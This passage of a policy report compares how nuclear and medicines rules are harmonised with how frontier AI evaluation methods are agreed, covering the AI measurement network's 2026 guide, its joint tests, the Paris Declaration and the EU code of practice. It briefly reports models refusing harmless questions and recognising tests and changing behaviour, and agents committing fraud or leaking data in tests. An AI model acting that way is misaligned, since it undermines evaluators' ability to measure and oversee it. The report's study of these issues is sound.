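Public scoring has worked best against late adoption, and WENRA's members have closed most of their gaps since 2018. WENRA's key-word comparisons make it harder for a country to weaken a requirement in translation. But scoring the text cannot show how inspectors later interpret it.

ICH relies on its maintenance procedure, which puts a revision through much the same steps as a new guideline. Members can therefore adopt a revision late but cannot easily rewrite it at home. National law can add a delay, as it does in Australia each time the PIC/S manufacturing guide changes. A law that always referred to the current edition would avoid the delay, but it would let foreign officials change what Australian manufacturers must do.

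Regulators that accept each other's inspections have a stronger reason to watch for drift. Under their agreement, the EU and the FDA can each re-examine the other if its standards seem to slip, and the separate assessments for veterinary medicines gave them another chance to do so. These checks cover practice as well as text, so they are better suited than WENRA's scores to catching differences in how regulators interpret the same rules.

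Giving companies advance notice of a rule change so they can prepare also gives opponents time to object. The NRC planned to put expiry dates on some of its regulations, including one that requires reactor designers to assess aircraft impacts. It withdrew that part after significant objections and moved the issue to a separate rule, according to JD Supra's *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*. Expiry dates can also cause drift. Some future NRC rules will lapse within five years unless the agency renews them, so officials will have to reopen text that might otherwise have stayed in line with other countries' rules.

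None of these arrangements could stop a government that chose to leave. WENRA scores only its own members, and neither ICRP nor the IAEA has a vote on American regulations. EU law was binding and courts enforced it, but it stopped governing British medicines regulation once the UK left. Joint principles are weaker than EU law because a government can depart from them without leaving an organisation.

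Other pressures limited how far the two countries went. The NRC kept the linear model, contrary to the order's general aim, because it found no alternative with broad scientific support. The MHRA still needs foreign reviews, and drug companies want to run one trial for several markets. Reactor companies have a similar incentive, because a company that hopes to sell the same design in Europe will still have to show regulators there that doses are as low as reasonably achievable, whatever the NRC requires.

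## What government AI institutes have agreed and tested together

Governments began writing joint documents on frontier AI only in 2023, when they issued the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement on AI risks. Countries have therefore had little time to write these documents into national rules, and even less for those rules to diverge. Most of the technical documents come from a group of ten government institutes and offices, whose members have also tested AI models together three times.

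### Ten members and a new name

According to its *Mission statement* (2024), the group launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, six months after the Seoul Statement. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The members describe themselves as technical organisations, although the European Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act.

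In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), dropping "safety" from its name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the Network had refocused on the science behind evaluations. The American government had already changed its priorities in June 2025, when the commerce secretary told CAISI, the American member, to develop best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

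The narrower subject probably helped keep all ten members involved, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to count a model's correct answers. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026 and promised to turn members' shared lessons into detailed guidance that year.

### From risk assessment to measurement

The day before the launch, the members published a *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which says under six headings that assessors should produce results that can inform decisions, explain their methods, cover a broad range of real-world harms, consult people from many fields, repeat the work at regular intervals, and document it so that others can reproduce it.

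In the statement's most specific passage, the members wrote that assessors "can", rather than "should", set a risk tolerance level in advance and decide which safeguards will follow if a model exceeds it. They added that each member would "retain flexibility" to adapt any assessment to its own framework. A government could therefore set no tolerance level, or one far higher than its neighbours', and still act consistently with the statement.

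On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus about evaluations. Evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- choose settings that suit its purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its typical performance;
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts of the model's answers;
- estimate the uncertainty in their results;
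- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they used;
- present the main findings in terms that policymakers can understand;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open. One was whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which is an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. The others were what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools, instead of the model alone.

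By July 2026 the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France had each written a paper on one of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute, for example, advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision that a test will inform, start with light tests, and look deeper only where those tests find something. Each paper gives one member's view, not a joint position. None deals with risk models or report templates.

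### The 2026 guide to automated evaluation

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Network released its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is a 20-page guide for third-party evaluators, meaning independent organisations that test models for companies or governments. In an automated evaluation, software grades the model's answers, and often the grader is another language model, called a judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out the work roughly in this order:

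1. **Objective.** The evaluators decide why they are testing, for instance to compare two models or to assess the risk of misuse.
2. **Construct.** They define exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then look for benchmarks, which are existing sets of test questions or tasks, and check that these measure it.
3. **Protocol.** They fix the procedure, including which questions to use, how to phrase them and how to score the answers. Scoring must be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
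4. **Elicitation.** They adjust the prompts and settings and record every change.
5. **Debugging.** They start with small trial runs and read the transcripts for faults. A model may have found the answers online, refused harmless questions, or behaved differently because it recognised a test. The company hosting the model may also be running a degraded version of it.

The Network's most exact advice is to keep data separate during elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With 400 questions, an evaluator might explore with five, tune with 295 and score with 100. If the evaluator tuned and scored on the same questions, the prompts could fit the quirks of those questions, and the score would overstate how well the model does on new ones.

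This protection makes the final score less precise. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for all 400. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of questions in each set matters more than the set's share of the total.

The guide covers only part of what a government might want to know about a frontier model. The Network left out:

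- tests of safeguards, in which people try to get around a model's protections;
- tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser;
- tests of propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task;
- judgements by specialists of whether a model works at a professional level;
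- open-world evaluations, an emerging kind of test;
- how to build new tests;
- how to interpret the results.

The last exclusion matters most for aligning decisions. Two governments could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether it justifies releasing the model, as medicines regulators sometimes disagree about the same trial. The Network may cover some of the other excluded subjects later, and its members plan to work on agents next.

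### The three joint tests

Between 2024 and 2025, members of the Network ran three joint exercises that focused more on comparing testing methods than on what the results showed about the models. NIST and UK AISI present the scores as by-products.

In the pilot, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about short passages of text) and MMMLU (knowledge questions in several languages). The three teams met weekly and recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The exercise showed that minor differences in method could affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

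Nine members, all except the US, took part in the next exercise, which the Network announced on 10 February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages had only part of the set. A judge model and human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable.

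The same nine members ran a larger exercise on AI agents in 2025, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates to 17 July. In one part, led by Singapore, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages and checked whether the agents committed fraud or leaked private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores than in the previous exercise.

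| | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise: fraud and data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Ten | Nine |
| Models tested | Two with downloadable weights | One closed, one with downloadable weights |
| Average share of acceptable or passing results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Judge models | One | Two |
| Largest disagreement between judge and people in any language | 18.9% (Japanese) | 36% and 41% for the two judges |

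The two columns are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed. The agents' low scores also partly reflect skill rather than safety, since an agent that could not use a tool could be marked as failing a harmless task. Such failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Still, agents often carried out harmful requests in whole or in part, which gave the institutes reason for concern.

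The British institute led the other part of the agent exercise, on cybersecurity. The British, Australian and EU teams first ran two models on two public benchmarks with the same settings, and then each team varied different settings to see how the scores changed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

The July 2026 guide does not cover the main subjects of the two larger exercises, chatbot safeguards and agent behaviour. Only the pilot clearly falls within its scope. The members first agreed on the kind of test that is easiest to standardise, but models increasingly work as agents.

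### Why the results differed

Test settings caused some of the differences. In the cybersecurity part, one model's accuracy fell as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other's barely changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes, but the institutes warned that a low limit could lead testers to underestimate more capable models. The two models also ran into software faults in 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so two institutes could get different scores on the same benchmark if only one had repaired its test environment.

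The method of counting can matter even more. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and that testers give it ten independent attempts per task. There are at least three reasonable ways to report the result:

- The average success rate is 20%.
- The share of tasks that the model solves at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.
- The share of tasks that it solves in most of the ten attempts is below 1%.

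All three testers could be following the Network's guide, which asks them to choose a method that fits their purpose and to document it.

Results also varied with the grader. In six of the ten languages in the multilingual exercise, the judge model's ratings differed from those of human annotators on more than 5% of the answers. Many disputed answers began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair in their possession could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and recommended legal advice. The judge model rated the answer acceptable because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

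Human annotators in the agent exercise also disagreed with each other. They had to decide whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some preferred to mark unclear cases as a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked them "not applicable".

National law affected how some answers were judged. The Canadian institute, which was responsible for Cantonese, judged answers by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for anything illegal there. An institute in a country with a longer copyright term could have failed a model for an answer the Canadian institute accepted.

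The exercises can't show how closely ten independent institutes would agree on a model, because the institutes mostly divided the work. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia also ran their own, each in one language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises Kenya's limited part. Kenyan experts graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Kenya had a larger role in the agent exercise, where it wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools.

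### The Paris Declaration

The Network's texts come from technical staff. On 9 November 2026, heads of state and government and company chief executives signed a political text on the same subject at a meeting that President Macron hosted. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording, and the French presidency calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

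The signatories made three promises about evaluation:

- They would establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared standards, tools and methods.
- They would publish the findings of their evaluations in a standard format, apart from sensitive ones, so that readers could compare them.
- They would create a shared repository open to the public, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

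They also recognised that the Network could help make methods and results comparable. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control. The text also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The first list of signatories to the Paris Call had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations also signed, according to Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day's Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did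 not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK are on the Dutch list, which leaves out Singapore, the country that led much of the joint testing.

The wording also differed between governments' versions. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. The word appears only in the introduction, and the Canadian government may have posted an earlier draft. Still, a developer who read only the Canadian version would not know that the other governments had called for progress on verification.

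CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also sets no deadline. When European nuclear regulators signed their pledge in 2005, they already had a finished list of requirements and a deadline for adopting it. The Paris signatories promised to write a framework and later follow it.

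### Could a reviewer score these texts?

To score the AI texts as WENRA's members scored the reference levels, a reviewer would need to know who must do what and what counts as having done it. The Network's guide is addressed to evaluators, who have no duty to follow it. As written, it gives a reviewer no way to judge whether a country or developer has met it.

Reviewers can sometimes score a requirement even when its wording is general. The level on combustible gases requires only that the threats "shall be managed", but reviewers could check whether Finnish or Spanish plants had a recognised way of managing them, because engineers know what hydrogen does in a reactor building and have several proven solutions. Testers of AI models have nothing comparable for elicitation. Nobody knows the best score a model could reach, so a reviewer can check how hard a tester tried but not whether the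 tester got the model to reach that score.

Other passages would need only small changes. The numbers in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Passage | What a reviewer could check today | A version that a reviewer could score |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors can define risk tolerance in advance (2024 statement) | Nothing, because it is optional | Before testing a model, the developer shall publish the result that would make it add safeguards or delay release |
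| Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately (February 2026) | Whether a published report does so | The report shall list every test with its version, settings and elicitation methods |
| Evaluators should tune and score on different questions (July 2026) | The tester's records, if they are available | The final score shall use only questions that the testers did not use for tuning |
| Evaluators should check judge models against people (July 2026) | Whether the tester did any checking | People shall grade at least 200 randomly chosen answers, and the report shall give the rate of disagreement |
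| Elicitation should be effective (July 2026) | A record of what the tester tried | None for success; a rule could set a minimum effort |
| Signatories will publish findings in a standard format (Paris) | Nothing until the format exists | The signatory shall publish its findings in the agreed format within 60 days of a test |

With sentences like these, reviewers could check both rules and practice, as WENRA's members did. They could look for the key words in a country's laws and official guidance, and read developers' published reports to see what testers do. They would need access to the testers' records to check that the questions used for tuning were separate from those used for scoring.

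Most of the rewritten sentences concern how people test and report. A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that performed badly on every safety test. The sentence on risk tolerance comes closest to controlling a decision, but it lets the developer choose its own limit. A shared limit would require governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The 2024 statement left that to each member, and the Paris signatories did not attempt it. Nuclear regulators did agree on some limits, such as requiring plants to withstand natural events with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000.

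### How tests go stale

Even a well-written requirement loses value if it names a test that no longer works. The Network's guide warns evaluators about two ways a test can stop working.

A test becomes saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose two models take a test with 200 questions and score 60% and 75%. The gap of 15 points is more than three times its standard error of about 4.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A year later, their successors score 97% and 98.5%. The new gap of 1.5 points is about equal to its standard error, so the test can't show which model is better. It also can't show how well either model would do on harder questions, which is often what a safety assessor wants to know.

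A test becomes contaminated when its questions, or very similar ones, enter a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would solve a share *p* of new ones, its score is

c + (1 − c)p

A model that can solve 60% of new questions would score 72% on a test if it had memorised the answers to 30% of the questions (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). If one country tests a model before the questions reach its training data, and another tests a later version afterwards, the score could rise by 12 points without any improvement in ability. GSM8K had been public for about three years when the institutes used it in their pilot, so memorised questions could have raised the scores. The pilot was about methods, however, and its purpose did not depend on the scores.

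Evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping the questions or answers private, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to check. The multilingual exercise's prompts are on GitHub, where any developer can download them. If the Paris signatories put test questions in their public repository, they could speed up contamination. They could avoid this by publishing protocols and scoring software while holding back the questions, as the Canadian institute recommends for some sensitive datasets.

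Institutes may therefore have to replace their tests every year or so. In the adoption model described earlier, when the text changed that often, fewer than half of countries on average were using the current version, even with fast adoption. Institutes would also have to repeat the work of translation and review each time. For each language with the full set of 699 prompts, people had to read about 1,400 answers from the two models after the translation was done. A small institute could easily spend most of its time catching up.

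Replacing a test also breaks the comparison with earlier models. Testers can partly restore it by running the old and new tests on the same model. If that model scores 80% on the 2026 test and 55% on the 2027 test, the new test is harder, so a later model's 60% on the new test is not a decline from 80%.

Governments could keep more of their rules aligned by separating the testing method from the list of tests. A rule that final scores must come from unseen questions remains valid when the questions change. The Network could update the list of recommended tests each year, and national rules could refer to the current list without each country having to adopt every update separately. That would give foreign institutes some say over what domestic developers must do, an objection that also applies to Australia's use of a shared manufacturing guide.

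The method will also become outdated, though probably more slowly. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and some may do so without mentioning it in their answers. The Network's guide recommends that evaluators report any signs of this they see, but treats measuring the cases models do not mention as an open research problem.

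## How shared AI testing methods enter national rules

A joint testing method binds nobody until a law, an official code or a contract refers to it. In December 2026 several frontier AI rules contained wording that could incorporate such a method, but most of these rules required developers to publish how they manage safety and let them choose their own tests.

### Frontier AI duties in December 2026

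Some governments rely on voluntary arrangements, so the table lists these alongside the laws. The details of the American state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The details on South Korea and China come from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

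| Instrument | Legal force | Main duty or promise |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act binding; code voluntary | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
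| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary | Give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models |
| US company accord | Voluntary; six companies | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Binding | Closer scrutiny of high-performance systems, with about 10²⁶ calculations in training as a reference point |
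| Framework from China's standards committee TC260 | Official guidance | A separate tier for advanced systems |
| Japan's 2025 AI law | Binding, but without penalties | Cooperate with the government |
| British testing arrangements | Agreements with developers | Give the AI Security Institute early access to models |

The EU's law comes with by far the most detailed text on how good the tests must be. A developer can probably meet its duties in California and New York with tests no other company uses, as long as it publishes and follows its framework.

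The US federal framework rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Security agencies build a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the government asks for early access to any model that crosses a classified threshold. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts cannot catch mistakes. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), the administration finished the framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. An official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

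In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the company accord, which contained four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force in December. Each company promised to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the year. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

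### Wording that could bring a joint text in

The EU AI Act offers the strongest route for shared testing methods to enter law. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The act does not name the protocols, so a method that testers in many countries use could become one of them.

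The code of practice explains how a developer can meet this duty. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security with several openings for outside texts:

- Developers that sign the code "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same ground.
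- When they list a model's possible risks, they must consider information from "initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", if the EU's AI Office has endorsed the initiative for this purpose.
- They can help to show that a test is reproducible by using "technical model evaluation standards".
- The drafters wrote the list of risks that every signatory must assess by "taking into account international approaches", and they could do the same when they revise the code.

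The second opening mentions the Network by its old name, but it concerns identifying risks, not testing models. It also depends on a decision by the AI Office.

The code often requires signatories to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". The Network calls its July 2026 guide a best-practice document, so a developer that did everything in the guide and nothing more could fall short of the code wherever the state of the art is the standard. The definition keeps developers from treating an ageing checklist as sufficient, but it also means that the AI Office cannot simply accept the guide as proof of compliance.

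Harmonised standards would carry more weight than the code. The act lets developers rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published", and developers who follow such a standard gain a presumption of conformity, whereas following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Network is not a standards body, so its methods would have to reach the European bodies CEN and CENELEC through experts on their committees or through an international standard. NIST has been preparing a text that could feed into an international standard. In 2025 it outlined a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text for standards bodies to develop, which it wanted to fit "with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing". ISO and IEC are the main international standards organisations. In August 2026 NIST also opened a 60-day consultation on AI 200-2, a separate draft framework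 for testing.

California's SB 53 refers to standards more loosely. It requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because the law does not specify which standards to use, one company could describe how it uses the Network's guide while another describes a different set of standards, and the two frameworks would be hard to compare.

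The Paris Declaration of November 2026, in the version published by the Dutch government, commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording would let governments choose the standards. A ministry in a signatory country could recognise the Network's guide by announcement, much as Britain's nuclear regulator adopted the WENRA list with one sentence in a guide for inspectors. The companies that signed would then have publicly promised to follow the guide, though nobody could penalise them for breaking the promise.

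Auditors will also need criteria soon, because Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 and the six companies in the accord must each hire an auditor well before then. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor can confirm that the company follows them without learning whether they are any good. Some advice in the Network's guide would work as criteria for every company, such as keeping full logs of each test and never tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score. An auditor can check both from records.

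Governments can also adopt shared testing methods through procurement, without legislation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST hopes that better evaluation practices will "inform AI procurement and implementation decisions". When a ministry buys an AI system, its contract can require the seller to report test results according to a named document. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with the US testing centre CAISSI (formerly CAISI). It is meant to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Contract terms apply only to the models that governments buy, but the largest developers all want government customers.

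Testing agreements between governments and developers currently offer the least room for shared methods. The American framework asks for "up to 30 days" of access and measures models against a secret benchmark, so foreign institutes cannot tell whether the benchmark follows the Network's advice. Britain's agreements also depend on decisions in Washington. The Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving the AI Security Institute early access to models, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

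### The EU's evaluation appendix and the Network's guide

Appendix 3 of the EU code requires signatories to test their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. A test lacks it if, for instance, the model saw the questions during training. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model will behave outside the test. Reproducibility means others using the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

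The Network's guide covers much of the same ground.

| Subject | EU code | Network's guide | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Large enough samples, repeated runs, no test data in training, checks on human graders | Sample sizes based on statistics, repeated trials, separate tuning and scoring questions, checks of judge models against people | Close |
| External validity | Document how the test differs from real use | Make the test resemble real use as far as is practical; report signs that the model recognised a test | Close |
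| Reproducibility | Outside reproduction, or secure release of data and code to the AI Office, among other options | Keep logs, settings and the versions of the model and code | Partial: no regulator receives them |
| Elicitation | State of the art; at least as good as that of likely attackers | Adjust prompts and settings to suit the purpose, and record each change | Partial: no comparison with attackers |
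| Safeguards | Test them under attack | Outside the guide's scope | None |
| Staff and time | Qualified staff; about 20 working days for most tests | No minimum | None |

The two texts agree on how to measure carefully but differ on how much testing is enough. Under the EU code, testers checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon must match the tools and effort of a capable attacker, including further training of the model where that matters. The Network asks only that testers draw out a model's abilities to a level relevant to the purpose of the test. It also leaves open whether cheaper evaluations count as good practice, while the code's signatories must give testers enough computing budget for long runs and repeats. This difference is understandable, because many of the Network's intended readers are small organisations and the code's signatories include some of the world's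 richest companies.

Another passage in the code limits how much the guide can contribute. During development, signatories run "lighter-touch" tests at chosen moments, and these need not meet Appendix 3. The code's example of such a test is an automated evaluation, the only kind the Network's guide covers. Developers may also use automated tests in the full pre-release assessment, where Appendix 3 does apply, but that assessment must also cover subjects the guide omits, such as safeguards.

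The guide may be most likely to gain influence in Europe through independent evaluators. The code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the developer searches early and finds none or the model closely resembles one already judged safe. The Network wrote its guide for such evaluators. If several of them adopt it, developers will receive reports based on the same method, whatever the AI Office decides about the guide's status.

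### Who drew on whom

The Network took the most from the United States. It credits NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests that NIST released as a draft on 30 January 2026. The draft's three parts cover objectives and the choice of benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. The two main sections of the Network's guide have almost the same titles as the first two parts. The guide has no section matching the third because the Network's members left out the interpretation of results. The Network also took three principles for designing a test from the draft: comparable scoring, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. It changed some terms, replacing NIST's "performance optimisation" with "capability elicitation", for example.

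In a footnote, the Network notes that Appendix 3 of the EU code requires the three qualities. Its drafters therefore knew the appendix, but their advice on how to achieve those qualities mostly cites NIST and the British and Singaporean institutes.

The three qualities may come from earlier research. In November 2024, eight months before the Commission published the code, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed four standards for evaluations under the AI Act: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The code lists the first three in the same order, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because experimental researchers in many fields have long used the same terms. The code omits portability, which seems the most useful of the four for testers in other countries.

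So far, the joint text has borrowed from national and regional documents, as the EMA and FDA principles on AI probably did. It can still be useful because it passes American methods on to members such as Kenya that have not written their own. But no one has yet based a binding rule on it.

The Network also based its guide on a NIST draft that could change. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and researchers at Princeton University urged it to treat reliability as a separate objective, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough. An agent that completes a task in eight of ten attempts may be accurate on average but too erratic to use. If NIST's final version includes such changes, the Network will have to revise its guide or let the two documents differ.

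Human uplift studies may follow the same path. On 24 November 2026 NIST asked for comments on its draft on these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for the new official term, super intelligence. The Network left uplift studies out of its guide, but they bear directly on European law. The code defines weapons and cyber risks partly by whether a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". If the Network starts from the American draft again, European and American testers could share a method for answering one of the most important questions about frontier models. That becomes less likely if the EU writes its own guidance first.

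### When a benchmark score has legal consequences

Under the EU code, a small difference in testing method can determine whether a new model needs outside evaluation. A developer can skip that evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one whose risks the developer has already judged acceptable, or which was on the market before the code. The developer must expect no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one, "within a negligible margin of error", on suitable benchmarks.

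Suppose a developer uses 120 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Following the Network's rule of thumb, the developer's testers explore with four questions, tune the prompts on 86, and keep 30 for the final score. The older model answers 60% of the 30 correctly and the new one 63%, a difference of one question.

With 30 questions for each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores near 60% is about 25 percentage points. The new model could be much more capable than the old one, or less, and the test would not reveal it. Scoring all 120 questions would reduce the margin to about 12 points but would break the rule against tuning and scoring on the same questions. To bring the margin down to 2 points, the testers would need about

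n = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,600

questions for each model. This formula treats the two scores as independent. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other, but it would still probably run to thousands.

The code directs developers to allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no figure. Officials could therefore disagree about whether a 30-question test can ever justify the exemption. A joint text could settle this without any change in the law by recommending how many questions a comparison needs for a given margin. The Network's current guide recommends calculating sample size statistically but leaves the target to the evaluator.

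### How far the EU's text reaches outside the EU

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code could shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. There is some sign of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' elicitation with Appendix 3.2 of the code. Three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are Chinese. The paper notes, for example, that some of Anthropic's results on weapons risks count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts.

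An advocacy group's scorecard puts some pressure on companies to explain themselves, but it does not make any regulator outside Europe use the appendix. It also shows that outsiders can apply the text to companies that never agreed to it. This is easier with a detailed document like the code than with governments' short joint statements.

### Do voluntary texts prepare the way for law or delay it?

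Scholars of international law disagree about how non-binding texts affect binding ones. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) call an arrangement "harder" when it is more binding, more precise, and delegates its interpretation to a third party. Governments often prefer softer arrangements because they are easier to negotiate, require states to give up less sovereignty, and let them learn while the facts are uncertain. A soft arrangement can then lead to a harder one. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack (2010) reply that this depends on whether states want broadly the same thing. Where their interests conflict, states may use a soft text to weaken or compete with a hard one.

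The nuclear record supports Abbott and Snidal, since European regulators agreed on their safety objectives for new reactors about four years before the Euratom directive. The American accord partly fits their account. Its undated promises were given dates within three months, which made the accord more precise but no more binding. The companies also choose their own auditors, so they have delegated little authority.

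In September 2026 political leaders called for something firmer. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later the list had 21 countries, but not the US, China, the UK, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). The leaders called on companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". This could mean that governments should require the tests or only that companies should make them compulsory in their own procedures, though news reports described it as a call for mandatory testing before release. The leaders also called on governments to coordinate common standards and on UN members to explore an international institution that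 could set standards and enable verification.

Seven weeks later the Paris Declaration cited this call as groundwork. Five of the nine countries on the Dutch government's list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the call. But the declaration omits the call's demand for mandatory testing. In it, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

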